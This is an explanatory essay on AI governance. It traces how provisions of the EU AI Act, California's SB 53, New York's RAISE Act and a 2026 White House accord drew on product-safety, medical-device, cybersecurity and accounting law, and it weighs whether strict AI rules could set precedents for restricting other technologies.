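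Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic fund called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is a major supporter of research and advocacy on AI risk. In 2025 it also set up a $120 million programme to speed up economic growth and scientific progress, partly by making it easier to build homes and infrastructure. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants most technologies to advance faster, particularly those that help people defend themselves. But in 2025 he suggested developing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare for dangerous AI. He had earlier given crypto tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI rules.

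Their usual reason for treating AI differently is that its worst outcome might be permanent. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks the United States approves medicines too slowly, explained this in 2023 using a bet with a 75 percent chance of doubling your money and a 25 percent chance of losing it. A gambler who stakes everything ten times in a row will finish, on average, with about 58 times the original stake. But that average comes from a few enormous wins, and the chance of having anything left after ten bets is under 6 percent.

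Alexander thinks that societies should take many risks with new technology but never stake everything on one. He regards the restriction of nuclear power as a serious mistake, since civilisation could have recovered from even a bad reactor accident, while a superintelligent AI or an engineered pandemic might kill everyone. Thierer shares his impatience with slow regulators but expects people to adapt to AI as they have to earlier inventions, so he sees no need to make an exception for it. They disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a person's opinion of reactors or apartment buildings doesn't determine their view on that.

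## How far have earlier technologies shaped AI rules?

The AI rules that governments have adopted draw more on laws about toys, medical devices, computer security and company accounts than on nuclear regulation, even though nuclear technology is one of the older technologies that people most often compare with AI when they argue about its dangers.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, nuclear power or the Cold War. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that combined AI with terms such as "arms control" or "Atoms for Peace", then checked their reference lists. She included only works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and recommended something for AI, so the review can't show how often researchers prefer other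 analogies. It also covers what researchers propose, which may differ a good deal from what officials do.

Hatz sorted the works by the problem they address. Several study the 1940s, when physicists tried to keep fission research secret and governments considered sharing control of the atom. The Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed that an international organisation take over all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that if an AI agreement locked in one country's advantage, rivals would see it the same way.

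Works on security strategy adapt ideas such as deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, suggest that countries could deter one another from trying to build superintelligence by threatening to attack the infrastructure it would need. Works on international institutions mostly discuss inspections and treaties. Works on domestic safety, which include the proposals for nuclear-style liability, look at how governments oversee reactors, investigate accidents and divide the costs. Hatz found these works quite optimistic about adapting proven methods.

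Her main finding is that researchers often use the analogy for purposes that don't require AI to resemble nuclear technology. They borrow nuclear vocabulary, warn against repeating nuclear mistakes, or try to widen the range of options people will consider. For example, Niels Bohr's proposal to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control of atomic energy makes an equally bold plan for AI look less eccentric.

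Hatz offers this in reply to critics who say the two technologies differ too much. It is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it also means that many of these works supply warning cases and political precedents, not guidance on what to write in a bill. And if an analogy is useful whether or not the technologies are alike, people can use it to support almost any conclusion.

Vermeer's RAND comparison is more specific about when each older approach would fit. An international system like that for nuclear technology might suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, takes great resources to acquire and use, and depends on equipment that inspectors can monitor. AI with minimal risks could be governed like the internet. Genetic engineering is the closer model for AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain. Vermeer was wary of using encryption as a model. He judged the nuclear record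 mixed. Only ten countries have ever acquired nuclear weapons, while President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 might have them by the 1970s, but the risk of nuclear war remains.

The trouble with this scheme is that an AI model can move from one category to another. Training a frontier model takes a vast data centre, which inspectors could find. If the developer then publishes the weights, other people can run the model on much smaller machines. A government that chose the nuclear approach for training might need the genetic engineering approach soon after the model's release.

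### An atomic energy agency for AI

In May 2023, Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The agency they proposed would inspect projects above a certain size or capability, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, and limit how companies deployed them.

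The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that countries don't divert it to weapons. Most countries declare their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors compare the declarations with what they find, and leave seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. If material is missing, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council. The system works as well as it does because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce and give off radiation.

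Most studies that Hatz read on this proposal stress its limits. Software changes quickly and is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies do much of the work, and governments don't agree about the danger the way they did after Hiroshima. The IAEA has also had trouble enforcing its rules. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

Some researchers reply that inspectors could track chips instead of software. Baker, who studied how countries verify nuclear arms treaties, thinks this could make the problem about as manageable as ones inspectors have already solved, if governments develop the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues also favour controlling chips, but they point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium and that published model weights have no direct nuclear parallel. Monitoring every large data centre would not let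 inspectors recall a file that people had already downloaded.

No such agency exists. In 2024 a UN advisory body on AI discussed an international institution with enforcement powers but recommended starting with a scientific panel. It cited as precedents the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the UN committee that has studied the effects of atomic radiation since 1955. The General Assembly created the AI panel in August 2025. A nuclear institution therefore contributed to a panel that governments adopted, but the only evidence of its influence is that citation. The climate panel would probably have been a sufficient model on its own.

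### Where the adopted rules came from

The table covers five sets of AI rules: the EU's AI Act of 2024, California's SB 53 of 2025, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026. It gives the most likely source of their main provisions and the best grade of evidence for each link.

| Rules | Provision | Most likely source | Evidence |
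|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Conformity assessment | EU product safety law | Copying, close to the highest grade |
| EU AI Act | Deadlines for incident reports | EU medical device law | Copying |
| EU AI Act | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk" | EU law on online platforms | Resemblance |
| SB 53 | Published safety frameworks | AI companies' own policies | Citation |
| SB 53 | Incident reports | Health care and transport | Citation, by expert advisers |
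| RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks | SB 53 | Highest grade, but within AI |
| RAISE Act | 72-hour incident reports | Computer security law | Resemblance |
| SB 315 | Yearly outside audits | Earlier AI bills | Resemblance |
| White House accord | Controls, auditor and board committee | Company accounting law | Close resemblance |

### Product safety in Europe

In 1985, after years of trying to agree on detailed technical rules for one product after another, the European Community decided to legislate only general safety goals and leave the details to standards bodies. Manufacturers would show that a product met the goals and put a CE mark on it. This EU system now covers toys, lifts, machinery and many other goods.

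The EU's AI Act extends the CE marking system for product safety to AI software. Before selling a high-risk system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, the developer must assess its risks, test it, document how it works, sign a declaration that it complies, and add the CE mark. For most high-risk uses, the developer carries out this conformity assessment alone. If the AI is part of a lift or a medical device, it goes through the assessment that the product already needs.

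Hatz also notes that the Act draws on product safety law. The Act's recitals place it within the EU's product safety framework and cite a 2008 decision that contains model clauses for future laws. The Act's drafters reused text from that decision.

The EU's AI rules borrow their method of checking compliance from its product safety system, which also covers lifts. Lifts and hiring software have almost nothing in common, so this is one of the strongest cases of borrowing between unrelated technologies. The EU would probably have regulated AI anyway, but without the product safety system it would have needed another way to check compliance. Its GMO law was a more famous model, but that law requires official approval, whereas most developers of high-risk AI certify their own systems.

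Product safety law suited general-purpose AI much less well. The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated systems according to their intended purpose, but the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT have no single purpose. During the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for these models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". That term comes from financial regulation, and the EU had already used it in the Digital Services Act of 2022, which puts extra duties on online platforms above a certain size. The similarity suggests that lawmakers may have drawn on that act, though heavier duties for bigger companies are a common idea.

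### Reporting incidents

The clearest textual evidence that earlier regulation shaped AI rules is in the EU's deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices gives manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. The AI Act gives developers of high-risk systems 15 days, 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread violation or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Both laws also let a company send an incomplete report first and finish it later, in nearly the same words, so the overlap seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

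For the most powerful general-purpose models, the Act requires reports but sets no such timetable. The Commission's guidelines and a code of practice fill in the details and also cover cybersecurity breaches. Neither document is binding, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains, but together they are the most authoritative reading of the law short of a court ruling.

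SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended incident reporting and pointed to existing systems in health care and transport. Scott Wiener, who had written both bills, then expanded SB 53 to follow the report. The experts also mentioned nuclear weapons, but only to argue that people can foresee a disaster without first observing one.

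California's 15-day reporting deadline matches the European one. American drug companies also have 15 days to report serious and unexpected side effects, so it's unclear from the number alone where California's deadline came from.

New York's AI law sets a 72-hour reporting deadline that probably came from computer security law. The state's financial regulator has required banks and insurers to report cyberattacks within 72 hours since 2017. EU privacy law has set the same limit for data breaches since 2018, and Congress chose it in 2022 for attacks on critical infrastructure. The deadline was already in New York's bill before anyone had decided to put the state's new AI oversight office inside the financial regulator, so the office's location makes the link look stronger than it is.

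### Published safety frameworks

California based the central requirement of SB 53 on an existing practice of the companies it was regulating. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The legislature noted in the law that major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, but not consistently enough.

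Anthropic published one of the earliest frontier AI safety frameworks in September 2023. It set out "AI safety levels", which the company modelled loosely on laboratory biosafety levels. This is the best-documented path from biology to AI rules, but the rules didn't take much from biology. California's SB 53 doesn't require companies to use levels. The biosafety levels themselves also didn't come from the recombinant DNA guidelines.

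New York then followed California. Its legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, before Newsom signed SB 53 that September. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. The new version follows California's text closely and cuts the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. Hochul, who had insisted on the change, said the law built on California's framework. Her statement and the differences between the two versions are strong evidence that California's law shaped New York's, but both laws concern the same technology.

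*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found four measures that recur in American and international rules for frontier developers, including safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessment, and described them as an emerging global baseline. Some of this overlap comes from governments copying each other, but some probably arose because they all regulate the same few companies and could all read the same voluntary policies.

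### Auditors and board committees

The White House accord resembles a system of corporate financial controls. Under the main terms quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company would adopt "robust internal controls", work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls were effective, and set up a board committee to evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors.

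American public companies have had a similar arrangement for their accounts since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Managers must assess their own controls over financial reporting. At larger companies an outside auditor must check that assessment, and a committee of independent directors supervises the auditor. The accord has the same three parts and uses the same vocabulary.

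Neither the terms that Rugaber and colleagues quote nor Duball's summary in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* mentions accounting. But the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, had already examined financial auditing, food and drug regulation, and cybersecurity as possible models for AI in a 2024 report on accountability. That was under a different president, so it shows only that the comparison was available. The likeness is too specific to dismiss, but confirming that accounting rules influenced the accord would take a draft or a statement from someone who wrote it.

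The accord also lacks much of what gives financial audits their authority. Sarbanes-Oxley created a board to oversee auditors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves that board's rules, standards and budget, according to the NTIA. AI auditors have no equivalent, and the accord is voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December but set January dates for the control standards, so they will hire the auditors before settling what the audits should check.

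Illinois went further in July 2026, when it became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028. They also resemble financial audits, but the AI bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 was a closer model and may have influenced Illinois more than accounting law did. That bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2026.

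### What the proposals of 2026 cite

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared the impact of AI to that of nuclear weapons and the industrial revolution, but he looked to more familiar products for rules. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted frontier models to be rigorously tested and audited, like cars, airplanes or drugs, and wanted releases blocked or reversed if they did not meet high safety standards.

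In his November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) draws on other AI rules. He proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a way to pace the whole frontier. He does not name an older technology as the model when he introduces them. He refers to SB 53 when discussing risk assessments, and says that the White House accord advocated steps similar to those he had already proposed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of its own framework, likewise presents its recommendations as going further than California and New York law.

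The embedded evaluators have older counterparts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and American bank regulators keep examiners at the largest banks. Either may have inspired the proposal, but putting an inspector on the premises is a simple enough idea that neither may have. Congress may never need to choose a model, since the proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

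"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. This is close to what arms control negotiators do, so a nuclear analogy would have been natural. But the request, as Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes it, refers only to "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". Fortune (2026) called the letter careful and slightly vague, perhaps out of regard for the regulatory environment. The signatories may well have had arms control in mind and thought it unwise to say so.

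Fortune reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks in 2026 because of export controls, the kind of law that once restricted encryption. This older form of control stopped two frontier models, which none of the new American AI laws had done.

### Why ordinary law is easier to copy

More of the text of adopted AI rules comes from product safety, computer security and finance than from the regulation of recombinant DNA, nuclear power or GMOs. The regulatory sandbox also comes from finance. The more famous cases of recombinant DNA, nuclear power and GMOs contributed more to voluntary documents, such as Anthropic's safety levels and the safety cases that some developers have promised to write.

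Ordinary law is easier to apply to AI than nuclear arms control, partly because somebody has already drafted it. An official with a deadline can take a clause on incident reports from the medical device regulation and adapt the wording, which nobody can do with the Baruch Plan, the 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy. Ordinary law also comes with people who know how to apply it. Europe had standards bodies and product inspectors before it had an AI Act, and America had large auditing firms seeking new business. An AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency would need a treaty, inspectors with rare skills, and the consent of governments that regard AI as a source of military power.

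Familiar rules also alarm fewer people. A company that already has its accounts audited will find it awkward to argue that audits are oppressive. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons, by contrast, leads to a long argument about whether AI is that dangerous. Legislators who disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction can still agree that a company should report an accident within 15 days.

Dramatic cases such as nuclear power probably had more influence as warnings than the adopted texts show. If a legislator decided against a licensing agency for AI because nuclear licensing had become so slow and expensive, the resulting law would not mention nuclear power.

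Copying existing rules is easy, but it also carries over old assumptions that can be a poor fit for AI. The EU ran into this problem when it tried to fit general-purpose models into product safety law. Borrowing from financial auditing raises a similar problem. Financial auditors can check a company's books against its bank statements, using standards that accountants have debated for decades. AI auditors have no comparable record to show whether a frontier model would behave safely after its release.

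## Would strict AI rules make it easier to restrict other technologies?

Much of the text of AI rules came from older law, and lawmakers could in turn take text or arguments from AI rules. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) warn that technology statutes are hard to remove and "also travel". Their example is a California flammability rule for furniture that in effect became a national standard and spread potentially toxic flame retardants. That example shows a rule on one product spreading between places. The broader worry about AI is that if the government may license or halt the training of a model, later legislators may find it easier to impose similar controls on brain implants, household robots or engineered microbes.

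The worry is justified only if four things are true:

1. The AI rules are general enough for lawmakers to reuse.
2. Later lawmakers see another technology as similar to AI.
3. The AI precedent changes their decision.
4. The added restriction does more harm than good.

Much of AI law would be easy to reuse, since almost any industry could report accidents within 15 days or hire an outside auditor. But legislators can already find such provisions in older laws. To require incident reports for household robots, they could copy the rules on medical devices, whether or not an AI law exists. The newest parts of AI law are harder to reuse, because a threshold measured in computing operations can't be applied to a microbe. A requirement to get permission before starting development would be easier to reuse, though the rules for drug trials and nuclear reactors are already somewhat similar.

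Frontier AI is unusual in combining a handful of developers, enormous data centres, a product that anyone can copy as a file, and a risk of catastrophe. A mirror bacterium might be as dangerous, but making one doesn't require a data centre. Quantum computers need costly equipment, but their best-known danger is to encryption. Lawmakers may still treat such technologies alike. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) points out that people who can draw a sensible line themselves are not protected if other voters, judges and legislators draw it somewhere else.

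The claim with the least evidence is that an AI precedent would change a later decision. Regulators did not apply the rules for nuclear reactors to fusion, and the biodiversity treaty's call for a halt to geoengineering did not lead to one for gene drives. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay from a group that studies the future of AI, adds that regulation made new American reactors uneconomic for decades while other industries kept growing and innovating. This is good evidence that a country can nearly stop one technology without stopping the rest. It doesn't rule out smaller effects, such as the spread of the linear no-threshold model from radiation to chemicals. Officials can also restrict a related field without an AI law to cite, as the reported request to pause cryptography research showed.

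Whether an added restriction would do harm depends on the technology. Few people in Britain would want to undo the spread of safety cases from chemical plants to oil platforms, and a ban on making mirror bacteria might prevent a disaster. Other restrictions could do great harm. AI Impacts quotes Scott Alexander's 2023 estimate that, without AI, there is at least a 50 percent chance that within a century "we end up dead or careening towards Venezuela". Alexander knew of only one other technology that could change this course, genetic enhancement, and thought it would be even easier to ban. AI Impacts replies that none of the specific problems he lists comes close to a 50 percent chance of death or dystopia. But if Alexander is right, AI rules that made it easier to restrict genetic enhancement would have one of the worst possible spillovers.

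### How a first restriction could lead to another

Volokh defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will later make one you oppose. His main example is gun registration leading to confiscation, and most of his other examples also stay within one subject. A slippery slope from one technology to another requires an extra step, which makes it less likely.

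One decision can make the next one cheaper to carry out. Volokh imagines a city that is considering cameras on its street lamps. A fifth of voters want no cameras, a fifth want cameras whose recordings the police soon erase, and 60 percent want cameras with face recognition and permanent records. In each group that wants cameras, 30 percent think they cost too much. If someone proposes face recognition at the start, it gets 42 percent of the vote and fails. Cameras with erased recordings pass with 56 percent. Once the city has paid for them, the objection to the price disappears and face recognition passes with 60 percent, though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

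To enforce limits on AI training, a government might build a registry of every advanced chip and its location. Officials could then easily use it to police cryptocurrency mining or scientific simulations. Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, two critics of an AI pause whom AI Impacts quotes, fear that an indefinite ban would need a worldwide police state. AI Impacts thinks ordinary institutions could enforce one, since most proposals focus on hardware and only a few companies can make the most advanced parts. To prevent spillover, the government could deliberately make the system hard to use for other purposes, as when a city buys cameras that don't work with face recognition. A registry could cover only the largest data centres, and the law could bar other agencies from using it.

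A law can also change people's attitudes. Most voters can't study every subject, so they may reasonably take a law's existence as evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound. But they have to guess what that reasoning was. If a law required licenses for frontier AI training, some voters would conclude that the government may require licenses for work that could kill millions of people. Others would conclude that it may require them for any research whose safety is unproven, which would include a good deal of biology.

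Volokh calls it plausible but unproven that a law can change people's minds. He expects this effect to be strongest when a subject is complex, few people have firm opinions about it, and the public trusts the lawmakers. AI is complex, but many Americans already have firm opinions about it. Volokh also expects a law to change fewer minds if the public sees it as a deal for special interests. Critics who call AI rules a gift to the largest companies may therefore be weakening the precedent they fear. Lawmakers could limit the effect by stating their reasons clearly.

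Restrictions can spread through steps that each seem too small to resist. For example, a legislature might regulate frontier models, then software that designs proteins, then the automated laboratories that such software controls. Volokh notes that busy voters ignore small changes, reporters lose interest by the sixth or seventh step, and politicians don't want to look extreme by opposing a small change. The US government's list of restricted communications equipment grew somewhat like this, from equipment from five Chinese companies to new foreign drones and then routers. One safeguard is to require a new vote for each addition, with evidence about that technology alone.

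The first law may also shift political power. In Volokh's example, a government legalises marijuana but bans advertisements for it, and the new industry has the money to lobby against the ban. Compulsory AI audits would create an AI auditing industry, which would profit if legislators extended audits to robots or implants. Strict rules might also shrink the AI companies that now fund campaigns against regulation. The main obstacle to restricting another technology would be that industry's own lobby.

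A victory can make a movement look stronger even if its actual power hasn't changed, so that legislators give way to it more easily. Supporters of gun control expected this effect after the House passed the Brady handgun bill in 1991. The effect is probably limited in AI because several prominent supporters of AI rules want looser rules for other technologies. Volokh suggests a package that gives each side something it wants, so that neither gains momentum. For example, Congress could combine AI licensing with faster approval of nuclear reactors.

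Fear of a slippery slope is also harmful in itself, because a rule that most voters consider good may fail if enough of them expect a worse one to follow. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency. It is a reason to estimate how large the danger is.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an AI rule costs companies $5 billion to obey and lowers the chance of a $15 trillion disaster by 1 in 1,000. The reduction is worth $15 billion, so the rule's direct net benefit is $10 billion.

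Suppose also that there is a 50 percent chance that the rule is general enough to reuse. If it is, there is a 50 percent chance that lawmakers later see robots as similar, and if they do, a 20 percent chance that the precedent leads them to pass a restriction they would otherwise have rejected. Multiplying these chances shows that the AI rule raises the probability of a restriction on robots by 5 percentage points, say from 10 to 15 percent. If that restriction would do $40 billion more harm than good, the expected cost of the spillover is 5 percent of that, or $2 billion. The AI rule would still have an expected net benefit of $8 billion. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

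| Assumption changed | Direct net benefit ($ billion) | Expected spillover cost ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Chance of the later restriction rises by 25 points | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Later restriction does $200 billion of net harm | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Later restriction does $40 billion of net good | 10 | −2 | 12 |
| Ten technologies face the same added risk | 10 | 20 | −10 |
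| AI rule cuts the disaster risk by 1 in 10,000 | −3.5 | 2 | −5.5 |
| AI rule cuts the disaster risk by 1 in 100 | 145 | 2 | 143 |

The reduction in disaster risk matters most. If it is smaller than 1 in 3,000, the rule isn't worth its compliance costs even without any spillover. If it is larger than about 1 in 2,100, the rule is worth passing despite the spillover. Precedent changes the answer only between those two figures, and people's estimates of AI risk differ by far more than that. If ten technologies were at risk, the range would run from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 600.

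Someone who thinks a strict AI rule would substantially reduce the risk of catastrophe has little reason to reject it because of the precedent it might set. Concern about precedent deserves more weight when a rule would bring small benefits and is worded broadly enough to affect many technologies.

### When AI laws cover ordinary software

Broad definitions of AI are the closest existing example of this spillover. *The Patchwork Problem* (2026), an article by the law firm Much Shelist, criticises Utah's definition for covering any machine whose predictions, recommendations or decisions affect the physical world or a virtual one. Read literally, that could include a thermostat. Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviewed 100 laws, strategies and agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would cover a cheap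 calculator, and about a third of the documents had no definition.

The practical problem is smaller than these figures suggest, because many of the documents aren't legally binding. Even in a binding law, a broad definition may restrict little by itself. The EU's AI Act, for example, defines AI broadly but applies its strictest requirements only to certain uses and to the most powerful models.

Gaske (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation, Minimum Viable Products, and Partitive Innovation*, explains how the cost could still reach other markets. A minimum viable product is a basic first version that a start-up releases to find out whether anyone wants it. Software companies can usually release one, update it every few weeks and answer for any harm afterwards. If an AI law also covers their product, they may have to assess it before release and at regular intervals afterwards. This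 would make each experiment more expensive and keep some companies from entering the market.

Gaske calls the process that leads to such laws "partitive innovation." A company uses a very general technology to make a product for one market, lawmakers respond to that product with broad rules, and the rules then hamper unrelated uses of the same technology. The essay's two examples are a failed 2023 California bill on automated decisions and a draft of the EU's AI Act. They show the kind of wording that could cause the problem, but not how many start-ups it deterred.

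A single law that covers both chatbots and spreadsheets isn't itself a precedent, but other legislatures may copy its definition of AI. According to Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), existing and proposed laws almost always take their definition of AI from one of four families, so one legislature's overbroad wording can easily end up in another's bill. Whole bills seem to be copied less often. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, compared 1,804 American bills with three well-known templates and found at most 25 that closely matched ten or more sentences of one. The comparison could have missed copying from other sources, and all of this copying is within AI law.

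Regulators can later narrow a definition that is too broad. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) try to separate AI from simpler software. They exclude linear regression, Excel formulas and basic database queries, according to Hogan Lovells' *What is an AI system*. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* warns against excluding too much, and argues that the Act must still cover logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, when officials use it to decide who gets public benefits. Wrongly denying someone benefits does the same harm whether the decision came from a simple formula or a neural network.

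### A disaster without rules

Weak AI rules could also lead to restrictions on other technologies if they allowed a disaster that frightened the public. Volokh accepts that blocking a modest measure sometimes makes a harsher one more likely. The response to a disaster can also extend beyond the problem that caused it. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress passed a law in 1962 requiring manufacturers to prove that all new drugs worked, even though thalidomide's main problem was safety rather than effectiveness.

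This argument is weaker if the disaster is very unlikely. Suppose an AI catastrophe would raise the chance of a harmful restriction by 50 percentage points for each of ten technologies, and each restriction would cost $40 billion. The expected cost of the backlash would be $200 billion, but a rule that lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save only $0.2 billion, a tenth of the $2 billion spillover in the first example. The rule would have to lower the chance by 1 percentage point to offset the spillover. The argument therefore works best for rules that prevent fairly likely accidents that are large enough to cause a panic but far too small to end civilisation.

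A strict but narrow AI law might protect other technologies. If Congress required licences only for AI systems that could cause mass deaths, a company making robot vacuum cleaners could argue that Congress had reserved licences for exceptional dangers, which its products don't pose. Nuclear history provides some support for this idea, since Congress never extended its secrecy rule for atomic weapons to cryptography.

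But people may forget that a rule was meant to be exceptional. In 1977 the Supreme Court let a performer sue a television station that had broadcast his entire act, and stressed how unusual the claim was. Volokh notes that lawyers regularly cite the case as if it had approved the much broader right to control the use of one's name or likeness, though the court had expressly left that question open.

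### Drafting rules that are hard to reuse

Narrow definitions are the most direct way to limit the reuse of AI rules for other technologies. California's frontier AI law, as published by Counsel Stack, defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The law covers a developer only if it uses at least a set amount of computing power for training. These criteria could not apply to a microbe or a spreadsheet. But a specialised model for designing viruses might also fall outside the law, however dangerous it was. Precision doesn't always weaken protection, though. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) argues that using the term "AI" vaguely lets companies write their own rules, and that no AI bill of that session covered everything people call AI.

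Size thresholds are clear and hard to transfer to other fields, but they quickly become outdated. The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Weitzel notes that within four months of the bill's final version, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that beat several frontier models and reportedly cost about $5.5 million to train. OpenAI had also made large gains by using more computing power after the user asks a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. Dickinson and Frazier worry about the opposite error, that ordinary models will eventually cross a threshold meant only for the largest ones. A regulator could keep adjusting the number, but that discretion would make the law easier to extend.

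*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that computing power and model size are poor proxies for most harms, and favors regulating particular uses, such as hiring or lending. This approach protects people better against everyday harms but is less suited to a model that could be dangerous in many ways.

An expiry date forces legislators to justify a rule again. Dickinson and Frazier recommend expiry dates, compulsory reviews of whether a law worked, and "sunrise" clauses, which delay a law until the regulator has the expertise to enforce it. Expiry dates don't reliably limit how long a rule lasts. Congress, for example, made its temporary ban on internet access taxes permanent. Protections can also lapse because legislators fail to act, perhaps just as AI models become more dangerous. A sunrise clause leaves the public unprotected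 until the law takes effect, and opponents could keep it from ever taking effect by refusing to fund the regulator.

Gaske suggests clear limits on a regulator's authority and grace periods for small companies. Gaske also cites the Food and Drug Administration, which lets makers of medical devices that use AI get planned changes approved in advance. A grace period helps start-ups experiment, but a small company's product can still hurt people, and a threshold based on company size would do little about a small team with a powerful model.

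The easiest option is for the legislature to state in the law why AI in particular needs the restriction. Opponents of a later restriction on another technology could then quote those reasons, although no later legislature has to follow them. Reasons that are too narrow could also weaken the law. A judge who reads that Congress acted only to prevent mass deaths may hesitate to apply the law to a model that shuts down a hospital.

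The drawbacks of these choices are smallest in a law aimed only at catastrophic risks from frontier models, which needs to cover few systems anyway. They are largest in laws on hiring, credit or public benefits, where a simple program can do as much harm as an advanced one. In those laws, legislators could define the decision they want to regulate without mentioning AI. The rule would then cover more software, but people would have less reason to see it as a precedent for restricting new technology.
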